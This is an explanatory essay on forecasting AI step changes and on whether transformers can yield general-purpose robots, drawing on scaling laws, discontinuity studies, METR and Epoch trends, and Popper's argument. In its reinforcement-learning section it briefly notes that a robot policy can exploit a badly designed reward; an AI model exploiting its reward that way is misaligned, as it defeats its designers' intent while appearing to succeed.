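# Can the next AI breakthrough be predicted, and can transformers alone produce general-purpose robots?

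## What a step change, a transformer and a general-purpose robot are

Artificial intelligence (AI) usually improves gradually, but occasionally it makes a step change, an advance that lifts some measured ability well above its earlier trend. The transformer is the neural network design behind today's language models. A general-purpose robot, which nobody has yet built, could do most of the physical tasks an ordinary adult can, in places it had not seen, without new training for each task. One claim about AI is that nobody can forecast its next step change. Another is that transformers alone can produce general-purpose robots, which some researchers assert and others deny, partly because they mean different things by "alone".

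The claims belong together because anyone who forecasts when household robots will arrive assumes, knowingly or not, either that present methods suffice or that a new one is needed. If present methods suffice, the remaining work is to gather more data, build better hands and motors, and pay for both. Data, hardware and spending all leave records, so a forecaster can estimate a date by extending their past growth, though the trend may change. If a general-purpose robot needs a method that nobody has discovered, those records are of little use, because the robot cannot come before the discovery and its date is at least as uncertain as the discovery's.

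### Content, date and effect

A forecast of a breakthrough can cover its content (what it will be), its date (when it will come) and its effect (what it will make possible). Someone can predict one of these correctly without knowing the others. For example, a neighbour who has seen builders go into an empty shop may correctly predict that something will open by spring, without knowing whether it will be a bakery or a bank. Another neighbour may know that it will be a bakery but not when it will open, and both may fail to foresee that the morning queue will block the bus stop.

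On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted when the next AI breakthrough would come, but not what it would be. He said that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already written the key paper for it. Large language models gained that recognition in 2023. Brooks counts his prediction as correct, though he admits he was lucky with the year and says he had "no idea" that it would be language models. Counting it as correct is a little generous, because language models are themselves a product of deep learning and many outcomes could have qualified as the "next big thing".

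*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer about six months before the start of 2018, mainly as a better way to translate English into German and French. The method behind the next big advance had therefore already been published, but even a well-informed forecaster who knew about it did not know what it would lead to. If robots need another such method, it may also have been published already, so the distinction between existing and undiscovered methods is less sharp than it looks.

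Effects are harder to predict than dates. In *What Will Transformers Transform?* (2023), Brooks predicted that by 2030 people would build surprising things with language models that no one had yet conceived, but he did not say what those things would be. In the same list, he made a prediction specific enough to be proved wrong, that there would be no viable robotics applications drawing on the serious power of such models before 2030.

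A forecast that gives a date is also hard to check unless it specifies the event it means. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, by Brooks, estimates that a research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes twenty years or more to spread, hardware takes longer, and a technology reshapes the economy only after more than fifty years of use at scale. Brooks first heard a talk about a car that drove itself along a German motorway in 1987. In 2026 he rode in one of Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco, where they were still a tiny share of the traffic. These estimates are one experienced engineer's rules of thumb, illustrated with examples he picked himself, and his figure for software is hard to reconcile with how fast language models have spread since 2022. Still, the first laboratory demonstration of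 a general-purpose robot and its arrival in ordinary homes could be many years apart.

### The transformer

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A transformer is a neural network that works on a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. Vaswani and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 in the original model), and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. Without the second vector, word order would not affect the next operation.

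That operation is attention. From each token's vector the network computes three more, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying it with matrices of parameters. It then compares the query of one token with the keys of all the tokens, and the closer the match, the more of that token's value goes into the result. With the queries, keys and values stacked as rows of the matrices Q, K and V, and with d as the length of a query or key, the formula is

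softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Take the tokens "The", "mug" and "fell", and follow what happens to "fell". Let d be 4. Suppose that the query of "fell" is (1, 1, 1, 1), and that the keys are (1, −1, 1, −1) for "The", (1, 1, 1, 1) for "mug" and (1, 1, 0, 0) for "fell" itself. Multiplying the query with each key, number by number, and adding up gives scores of 0, 4 and 2. Division by √4 makes them 0, 2 and 1, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If the values are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the new vector for "fell" is

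0.09 × (1, 1) + 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) = (0.76, 0.33)

"Mug" gets two thirds of the weight, so the vector for "fell" now includes information about what fell. In a real model, these numbers come from training rather than being chosen by hand.

Without the division by √d, "mug" would have received 0.87 of the weight, and the longer vectors of a real model would make the undivided scores larger still. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such lopsided weights leave almost no gradient, the signal used to decide which way to adjust each parameter. Their model ran eight attention operations in parallel in every layer, each with its own matrices, and then passed each token's result through a small neural network. It had six layers for processing the source sentence and six for producing the translation.

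Recurrent networks, the earlier models for text, processed a sentence one token at a time. Attention links any two positions in a fixed number of steps, and a chip can process all the positions of a training text at once, which made training much faster. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the tokens quadruples the comparisons. Tokens can represent words, patches of a camera image or, with some additions, a robot's movements.

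A language model learns by predicting the next token. Given "The mug", it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the text continues with "fell" and the model gave that token a probability of 0.2, the error is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. With a probability of 0.8, the error would be about 0.2. Training shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over enormous amounts of text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. A mask sets the attention scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights zero, so the model can't use the token it is supposed to predict.

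A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that relates a model's error to its size, its data or the computation used to train it. A common form is L = E + A/C^α, where L is the error, C is the computation, E is the error that would remain however much computation was used, and A and α are constants from the fit. If α were 0.05, ten times the computation would cut the error above E by about 11 percent. Developers can use such a formula to estimate a model's error before they pay to train it. If present methods are enough to produce general-purpose robots, predicting when they will arrive would require the same kind of extrapolation. But the formula applies only to the method used in the training runs it was fitted to. It also predicts average error, which can fall steadily without showing when a particular skill, such as tying a shoelace, will become reliable.

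### How a robot gets its policy

A robot's policy is the program that turns its sensor readings into actions. Engineers can write one by hand. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a car gate with four states (down, raising, up, lowering) and a rule for each event, such as raising the gate if it is down and a car arrives. Such rules work when the designer can list every situation in advance. A kitchen has too many situations to list, so developers turn to policies that a robot learns.

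In imitation learning, a person demonstrates a task while a computer records the sensor readings and the action that followed, and training adjusts the policy until its actions match the person's. *TeleDex* (2026), which presents a system for controlling robot hands remotely, reports that a simple network without a transformer learned to put a banana and then an orange on a plate in simulation. It learned from 120 demonstrations and succeeded in 16 of 20 trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be below 60 percent or above 90 percent. Still, a narrow task evidently does not need an advanced architecture.

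Errors compound when a robot learns by imitation. A slightly wrong movement puts the gripper somewhere the demonstrator never went, the policy has no example of what to do there, and the next movement goes further off course. In one remedy, DAgger, engineers let the robot run its own policy, have an expert supply the right action for every situation it reached, and retrain the policy on the old and new examples together. This works but takes more of the expert's time.

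In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions, a program scores them with a numerical reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely, so nobody has to demonstrate the task. Someone does have to design the reward, and Gammelli and colleagues warn that a policy can exploit a badly designed one in ways its designer did not want. Trial and error with a real arm can also be costly or dangerous, so developers do much of it in simulation. In AIhub's *Are humanoids the future of embodied AI?* (2026), a published conversation among researchers, Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, says that most modern humanoid robots walk with learned controllers, and he points to the practice of training in simulation and transferring the result to the robot. He credits the recent leap in what humanoids can do to better hardware, algorithms and training together. If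 he is right, a step change in robotics can come from combined improvements and does not require a single major discovery.

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance, for instance with a joystick or headset. Developers use it to collect demonstrations, and companies can also use it to make a robot do work it cannot do by itself. A video of a robot folding laundry does not show whether a policy or a person moved the arms.

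### Autonomy and generality

Judging such a film requires separate measures of autonomy and generality. Autonomy is the degree to which a robot works without a person steering it or stepping in when it fails. Generality is the range of new tasks, objects and places it can handle.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) also separates autonomy from generality. It grades autonomy in six steps, from a system that acts only as its principal dictates to one that performs all tasks without oversight. But the lower steps depend on the number of tasks as well as the amount of supervision. A system on the second step automates a single task, and one on the third automates a range of them. A welding arm that runs all night unattended would therefore rank low on autonomy because it only welds, which is a limit on its generality. The intervention rate,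 which is how often a person must help per task or per hour, measures autonomy separately from generality.

The help a robot gets from people can be hard to see. Waymo's taxis have no driver, but Brooks lists three groups of people who assist them: agents who take passengers' calls, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who come to shut doors left open. The cars still do most of the driving. How autonomous they are depends on how often people step in, and Brooks gives no figure for that.

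Several authors have instead built a single ladder. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) has five levels, from robots that each do one task to all-purpose ones, and sets the threshold of true general-purpose capability at the fourth, where a robot copes robustly with a broad range of unseen tasks. *A Survey* (2025), a review of robots that learn from simulators and world models, grades autonomy, task handling and adaptability to surroundings, and then combines them into one level. A ladder suits machines that improve in every respect at once. Most machines are lopsided:

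| | Autonomy | New tasks | New objects | New places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | High inside its cell | None without reprogramming | Very few | None |
| Robot vacuum | High, with occasional rescues | None | Steers around them | Most single floors |
| Teleoperated humanoid | None | Many, thanks to the operator | Many, thanks to the operator | Many, thanks to the operator |
| Human cleaner | High | Most | Most | Most |

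The factory arm's place is debatable. Gammelli and colleagues would call it automated rather than autonomous, because engineers have arranged its surroundings so that nothing unexpected happens. They reserve "autonomy" for robots that make decisions in surroundings nobody has arranged that way. The arm would lose its high score if it were moved into a kitchen.

Robot vacuums show that a robot can work in new places without being able to do new tasks. A company that Brooks founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes its engineers never saw, but none of them can wipe a table. Even the success with new places is limited. According to Brooks, no laboratory has yet demonstrated a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps.

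An employer may tell a cleaner once where the mop is and which room to leave alone. Such instructions do not count as steering. A robot could take them, and even ask questions, and still be autonomous, as long as nobody takes control of its arms.

The definition of a general-purpose robot does not require a human shape. As Brooks describes it, the argument for humanoids is that they could take over existing jobs without any change to how people do them, which would require them to be as good with their hands as a person. Biswas says that no working humanoids of this kind exist today. In the same AIhub conversation, Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol says she would rather build task-specific robots, several of which might together match what a person can do. Six such robots could together do all of a household's chores without any one of them being general-purpose.

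A teleoperated humanoid is at the bottom of the autonomy scale, but it can still show what robots lack. If an operator can load a dishwasher through the robot's own cameras and hands, they are good enough for that job, and the missing part is the policy. If a skilled operator keeps dropping the plates, the hands or the controls may be at fault, and a better neural network might not fix the problem.

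## Step changes and smooth trends in AI progress

To decide whether an advance is a step change, count how many years of progress at the old rate arrived at once. Extend the earlier trend to the date of the new result and see by how much the result beats it. If the quantity had been growing by a fixed amount r per year, then

jump in years = (new value − value the trend implied) / r

If the values had been growing by a fixed percentage, the formula uses their logarithms, because steady percentage growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

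The size of a jump depends on which curve the analyst expected to continue. Suppose the best parcel-sorting machine could handle 100 parcels an hour in 2020, 110 in 2021 and 121 in 2022. Growth of 10 percent a year would give 133 in 2023, but a new machine handles 266, twice that number. Doubling at 10 percent a year takes ln 2 / ln 1.1 years, so the machine is 7.3 years ahead of the trend. An analyst could just as reasonably have drawn a straight line through the three points, with growth of 10.5 parcels a year. That line gives 131.5 for 2023 and puts the machine 12.8 years ahead.

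### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) applied this kind of test to older technologies to learn whether AI progress was likely to jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 38 trends. Ten events put some measure clearly more than a century ahead of its trend, and another five put one between ten and a hundred years ahead. A further 48 events beat their trends by at least ten years, but those trends were too noisy, short or sparse for the jumps to mean much.

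Nuclear weapons are the plainest case of a step change. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the strength of TNT to twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. For short messages, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate, according to *AI Impacts*, a collection of the project's findings. Yet the cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, and a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words.

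The choice of curve matters as much in these cases as it did for the parcels. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if we assume ships had been growing along a straight line or by a steady percentage. But British warships had been growing along a curve that kept getting steeper, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

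About a third of the trends contained at least one large, clear jump. That is an upper bound for technology in general, because the group looked for trends that people thought had jumped. The two AI trends were smooth. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend, and progress in computer chess was so regular that a single data point four years ahead of the trend stands out. Fame is a poor guide to the size of a jump in other fields too. For example, Grace found no jump from penicillin in the figures for syphilis.

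One commenter on the LessWrong post *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects to this kind of analysis because an analyst can hide a real break in history by choosing a convenient measure and period. Grace's results partly support the objection. Nuclear weapons were an enormous jump in explosive power per unit of weight, but not clearly in power per dollar. Anyone who forecasts a step change, or denies that one happened, therefore needs to specify the measure.

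### How large the transformer's advance was

The transformer is a hard case because almost everyone now regards it as a breakthrough, yet it is difficult to find the jump. Vaswani and colleagues reported their results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. From English to German their large model scored 28.4. The best earlier single model had scored 26.03, and the best ensemble, a combination of several models, 26.36. From English to French it scored 41.8, against 40.56 and 41.29. (The abstract in one record of the conference has Vaswani and colleagues claiming less, 27.5 and 41.1.)

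The saving in computation was more striking, at least for French, where the model used about a fiftieth as much as the best earlier ensemble. For German, it used slightly more than the best earlier single model. The paper also showed that the design could parse English sentences, which suggested that it could be useful beyond translation.

A rough version of the test shows only a small jump in the German scores. Google's translation system had scored 24.6 in September 2016, and another Google model scored 26.03 the following January. At that pace, the score would have reached about 27.8 by June 2017, so the transformer was less than two months ahead of the trend. Two points are a very weak basis for a trend, but nobody would have guessed from these scores alone what the transformer would lead to.

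Specialists saw some of its promise at once. A peer reviewer for NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the paper, called the approach "quite strikingly different". In *Transformer*, Google's announcement that August, Uszkoreit (2017) recommended the design for language understanding in general. People who built language models recognized its value within a year or two, and by 2019 it was the basis of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Recognition outside the field took more than five years, until about 2023. By 2024, other researchers had cited the paper more than 100,000 times, according to the chip company NVIDIA, whose chief executive traced everything his industry was enjoying back to it.

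Later researchers have measured how much computation the transformer saves. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law with an extra term for the passage of time. They found that the computation needed to reach a given error had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. They then added a term for a proportional reduction in error shared by all transformers, and estimated that reduction at 4.6 percent. Other designs would have needed 7.2 times the computation to achieve the same reduction, with a 95 percent interval of 3.3 to 45.7 times.

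The transformer's 7.2-fold gain equals about 2.8 halvings of the required computation. At eight months per halving, that is nearly two years of algorithmic progress. This is too small for AI Impacts' list, which included only jumps of at least ten years. But ten years is a strange threshold for a field moving this fast, since at this rate ten years of progress would cut the required computation by a factor of about 30,000. Nearly two years of progress from one paper is a step change, though a modest one compared with the transformer's reputation.

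Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that no single number can describe the gain, because it grows with the amount of computation. They trained small transformers and small LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded them, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

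The reason lies in the exponent of the scaling law, the α in A/C^α, where C is the computation. Let the old design have the exponent a and the new one a larger exponent b. Setting the two errors equal and solving for the computation each design needs gives a saving proportional to C^(1 − a/b). If a is 0.06 and b is 0.08, the saving grows as C^0.25, so every ten-thousandfold increase in computation multiplies it by ten. These exponents are made up to show the mechanism, but the same mechanism produces the spread in the real estimates:

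| Source | Comparison | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Transformers against all other designs, 2012–2023 | 7.2 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM, small experiment, higher error | 7.9 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM, small experiment, lower error | 29 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM, at the scale of 2017 models | About 77 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM, extrapolated to the scale of 2023 models | 352 times |

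Ho and colleagues assumed that the transformer lowers error by the same percentage at every scale, which partly explains why their figure is so much lower. With their eight-month halving time, a 77-fold saving equals about four years of progress. That conversion is uncertain because the eight-month figure is an average that includes the transformer's contribution. If progress was slower before 2017, the saving would equal more years of progress at the earlier rate.

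Gundlach and colleagues estimate from extrapolated figures that the change from LSTMs to transformers accounted for 72 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the algorithmic gains they could explain by 2023. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The few smaller refinements they tested added little. The researchers conclude that progress is more "punctuated" than smooth, with long periods of tinkering between rare changes of architecture.

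The extrapolation is the weak part. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, about five orders of magnitude short of the scale in question, and that the effect of scale could change over that range. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale up. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than the figure of 352. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress has favoured large models, and explores an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once there is no more computation to exploit them.

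If the effect is real, it would explain why the transformer barely changed the trend. The benefits of this abrupt discovery arrived gradually, over several years, as developers paid for larger and larger training runs. The effect would also make the next discovery harder to spot, because a new architecture could look mediocre in a small experiment, or even worse than the existing one, and show its advantage only at a scale that nobody has yet paid for.

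### Trends that continue through discoveries

The most serious objection to the claim that the next step change is unpredictable is that a forecaster may not need to foresee the discovery itself. The argument that nobody can predict a discovery without already having made it concerns only the discovery's content. An aggregate trend can continue through a series of unforeseen discoveries, so its value at a future date may still be predictable.

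Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is the usual example of a smooth trend. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* describes how the techniques behind it reached their limits many times, and each time the industry found another way to continue. Software has improved similarly. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown, cites an earlier study in which Grace found that algorithms for chess, Go, physics simulation and other areas improved fairly smoothly from year to year.

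AI progress often follows a smooth trend, partly because many small improvements average out. A new method also tends to start out worse than the old one, and users switch once it is slightly better, so the best available performance hardly jumps when they do. And when a trend slows, a rich industry has a strong incentive to fund more research to keep it going.

A smooth trend can still mislead forecasters if they don't know what causes it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how long it takes for required computation to halve, at eight, six and seven and a half months. It argues that their agreement is a coincidence, because two concern training a model and the third concerns running it. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger transformers that share a refinement worth a constant factor of two. Their efficiency appears to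 grow by 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but does not grow at all when compared with a plain transformer. The apparent growth comes from rising spending on computation, so a forecaster who extends the 63 percent trend is assuming that this spending will keep growing.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, allows a more direct check. It combines the results of many AI tests into a single scale, on which GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch finds that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. This implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

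Extending the earlier rate forward from GPT-4 gives a forecast of about 154 points for September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month, according to Epoch, which is 13 points above the forecast. That gap equals more than a year and a half of progress at the earlier rate. Extending the later rate from GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, gives a forecast of about 166, roughly one point below Astra's score.

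So the trend predicted progress well for the year after August 2025 but poorly across the change in 2024. That change looks like a bend in the line rather than a single large jump. It roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that this innovation was equivalent to using ten times as much computation in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. The timing does not prove that reasoning models caused the bend. But if they did, an unforeseen method changed the trend, and extending the old line would have failed just when a forecast mattered most. Grace found such bends in 15 of the 38 trends she studied, and in 14 of those 15, at least one bend coincided with a jump.

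METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a measure with more intuitive units. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. Each rate fits its own period reasonably well, but over the next two years the faster rate would multiply the horizon by about 290 and the slower rate by about 13.

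The measurements are less certain than the curve makes them look. In March 2026 METR changed its modelling, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using METR's stricter horizon for tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. By then the best models had also exceeded what the test could measure. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. Models with horizons of 20 and 200 hours could therefore look much the same, and a step change above 16 hours would not show up in this measure.

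### Emergent abilities

A smooth, accurate trend in average error can hide sudden changes in what a model can do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one of the paper's examples, small versions of the language model GPT-3 got almost no answers right on a test of short sums, but accuracy jumped in the version with 13 billion parameters.

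Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring creates the jump. If a correct answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. That is 0.1 percent when p is 0.5, 3 percent at 0.7, 35 percent at 0.9 and 82 percent at 0.98. Accuracy on each token can therefore improve steadily while the share of entirely correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply.

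When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave GPT-3 partial credit for sums that were nearly right, much of the apparent jump disappeared. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. In image models, they produced apparent emergence by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

Their reply convincingly explains where many of the curves come from, but the curves still matter. Someone who needs a correct sum gains nothing from an answer with nine of its ten digits right, so for that person the all-or-nothing score is the right one and the ability does appear abruptly.

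The dispute has since narrowed but is not settled. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their pretraining error fell below a threshold, even with scores that change gradually. This is evidence that the choice of scoring method cannot explain every case. A second paper led by Schaeffer, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), found that scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast partly because they depend on how much probability a model gives to each wrong answer, as well as to the right one. After an ability appears suddenly, researchers can often find a related quantity that changed smoothly, but it is still difficult to pick that quantity beforehand and know what value will be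 enough.

### What a trend leaves open

A trend in capability also does not show which method will sustain it. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports the OpenAI co-founder's view that the field had an age of research from 2012 to 2020, then an age of scaling, and would return to research from 2026. Gundlach and colleagues similarly suggest that future progress may depend on new architectures, since refinements of the existing architecture have brought so little.

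Others give more credit to data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a small-scale study by Patel and Han from September 2026, compared the training text and model designs of 2019 with recent ones. On what they call a naive reading of the result, most of the progress up to 2024 came from better selection and cleaning of text. Epoch AI also thinks better data is the more likely explanation for a recent year in which models improved although training compute grew little. These explanations all fit a rising trend, but they lead to different forecasts. If most of the progress came from better data, the trend could slow when good data becomes scarce, and it would transfer badly to fields that start with little data.

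Physical work is one of those fields. Epoch's index and METR's time horizons are based on tasks done on a computer, so neither measures progress on physical tasks such as folding laundry. To extend the trend to robots, a forecaster would need evidence that robots have improved in step with the index, or a separate scaling law for robot data.

Without either, the history of flight is a better guide than the index. Aeroplanes gradually improved in speed and range from 1903, but they had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly across nonstop. In 1919 one did, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. A household robot faces a similar threshold, because a family cannot leave it alone with the dishes until it can finish nearly every load without help. Its usefulness could therefore jump while its skills improve slowly.

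Such a jump may be predictable. Grace argues that anyone tracking rocket speeds in the 1950s could have foreseen the jump in ocean-crossing speed that intercontinental missiles brought, even though it was not apparent from earlier crossing records. The equivalent for robots would be tracking how often they fail at each step of a chore and how quickly that rate is falling.

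## The argument that discoveries cannot be foretold

A forecaster in the 1950s could track the speed of rockets because rockets already existed. The philosopher Karl Popper, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge in any comparable way. His target was historicism, by which he meant the belief that scientific laws make the course of history predictable, as some Marxists thought economic laws guaranteed the end of capitalism. He summed up his argument in five statements, shortened here:

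1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.
4. Therefore no science of history can make predictions in the way theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore historicism fails.

Most of the dispute is about the second statement. According to *Popper and the Course of History*, a critical article in Mises Wire, Popper's reason for it is that anyone who could predict a piece of future knowledge would already have it, so it would not be future knowledge.

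### The wheel and the nuclear reactor

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with a story he credits to Popper. Somebody in the Old Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is. The speaker describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realizes that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

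MacIntyre restricts the claim to radically new concepts. He does not count Jules Verne's flying machines as an exception, because anyone who knew about birds and machines could combine the two ideas. The claim may therefore not apply to a good deal of AI research. The transformer combined attention, which earlier translation systems already used, with other familiar parts, so by MacIntyre's standard it may have been new without being radically new. Forecasters still failed to foresee it, because there were a great many possible combinations and nobody knew which would work.

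MacIntyre also argues from logic that the future of mathematics is unpredictable. His example is a computer program that names some mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet but somebody will prove within ten years. He says the program would need a general procedure for separating provable statements from unprovable ones, and the logician Alonzo Church showed that arithmetic has no such procedure. But Church's theorem rules out only a procedure that works for every statement. MacIntyre's program needs to name only some provable statements, which a program can do while giving no answer about the rest, so the theorem does not support his conclusion.

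In Walker and Deutsch's *Against Bayesianism*, an interview, the physicist David Deutsch restates Popper's argument using the example of someone forecasting energy use in 1900. The forecaster would have left out nuclear power, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could produce energy. Even a forecaster who somehow knew about nuclear power might have predicted that the world would burn much less fossil fuel by mid-century and that carbon dioxide would not build up. That forecast would also have been wrong, because nobody in 1900 could know that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear energy.

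Deutsch calls a claim about the future a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy if it claims knowledge that nobody can have yet. Astronomers can predict the orbit of Mars, as long as nobody gains both the ability and the desire to move the planet. Saying that people will solve a certain problem within a certain number of years is prophecy. When Walker reminds him of a passage in his own book about humans achieving immortality within a few lifetimes, Deutsch answers that he was wrong to write it if he meant it as a forecast. In *The Unknowable Future*, Zender quotes Deutsch as denying that a good explanation can give even the probability of such an outcome.

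### What remains predictable

Popper's first statement is hard to deny, but it concerns history as a whole. His argument counts against a particular forecast only if the event depends on knowledge that nobody has yet. Deutsch says that nobody can be sure which events those are, though he accepts that human knowledge is far more likely to change the atmosphere than the orbit of Mars. Popper's argument applies to a forecast about general-purpose robots only to the extent that such robots need a new method.

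The Mises Wire article objects that the second statement is true by definition and so proves very little. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, then nobody knows any of it now. The article compares this to a professor telling a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answers they don't know. The professor's reasoning does not show that there are any answers the students don't know, and Popper's logic likewise does not show that important discoveries are still to come.

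The article's author would nonetheless bet that discoveries are unpredictable, given how often they have surprised people in the past. The bet is sensible, but it relies on experience rather than logic, which conflicts with Popper's rejection of inference from past cases to future ones. The same experience is also evidence against forecasts that no major discovery is coming. Zender recalls that in 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson thought it extremely unlikely that new discoveries would ever overturn the fundamental laws of physics, but quantum theory and relativity soon did.

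Popper's third statement does not fully follow either, because people may know parts of the course of history even if nobody can know all of it. The Mises Wire article mentions people in the early twentieth century who foresaw television without knowing how to build a set, though it does not base its own argument on them.

MacIntyre's argument applies only to predictions that say how a discovery will work. In one of his own examples, a chess player always makes the same endgame moves as his identical twin. When the player hears that his brother faced the same position yesterday, he can predict that he will make his brother's move, but not whether he will move the knight or the bishop. Similarly, a forecaster in 2016 could have given a date for "the next big improvement in machine translation" without contradicting himself, because the phrase describes a discovery by what it does. To say how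 it worked, he would have had to make the discovery himself.

Popper's contradiction therefore applies to predicting the content of a discovery, not its date. Someone can predict a cure for a disease by 2040 without knowing what the cure is. The essay *Belief in Intelligence* describes a passenger who cannot predict the turns a friend will take while driving to the airport but can confidently predict that they will arrive. That confidence is reasonable because the friend knows the way. Researchers looking for an unknown method do not know the way, so a predicted date for their success can be logically consistent and still have little evidence behind it.

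Dates are uncertain for other reasons too. MacIntyre argues that people cannot predict decisions they have not yet made, that rivals mislead one another, and that accidents change events. A company's research budget for 2030 may depend on a meeting that has not taken place, and its competitors may be hiding their best results. MacIntyre thinks even a computer able to reason and move about would face the same limits. But he accepts that researchers can explain how often discoveries occur, so his argument does not rule out forecasts based on rates.

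A discovery's intended effect is easy to state, since a cure for malaria would by definition cure malaria, but its wider effects are much harder to predict. Brooks, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, doubts that either of the Wright brothers expected aeroplanes to lead to overcrowding at Inca citadels. Deutsch's forecaster of 1900 also shows that someone can know about an invention and still misjudge its effects.

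### Inventions that several people made at once

If several people often make the same invention independently, an observer could perhaps tell when some inventions are about to be made. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 such cases. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Bell and Gray both devised a telephone in 1876, and four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611. According to *William Fielding Ogburn*, a profile of the sociologist, he assumed that human ability stays roughly constant and that inventions mostly recombine earlier ones. More inventions therefore become possible as older ones accumulate. Even a clever person in the Ice Age could not have built a tram, because the inventions it combines did not exist yet.

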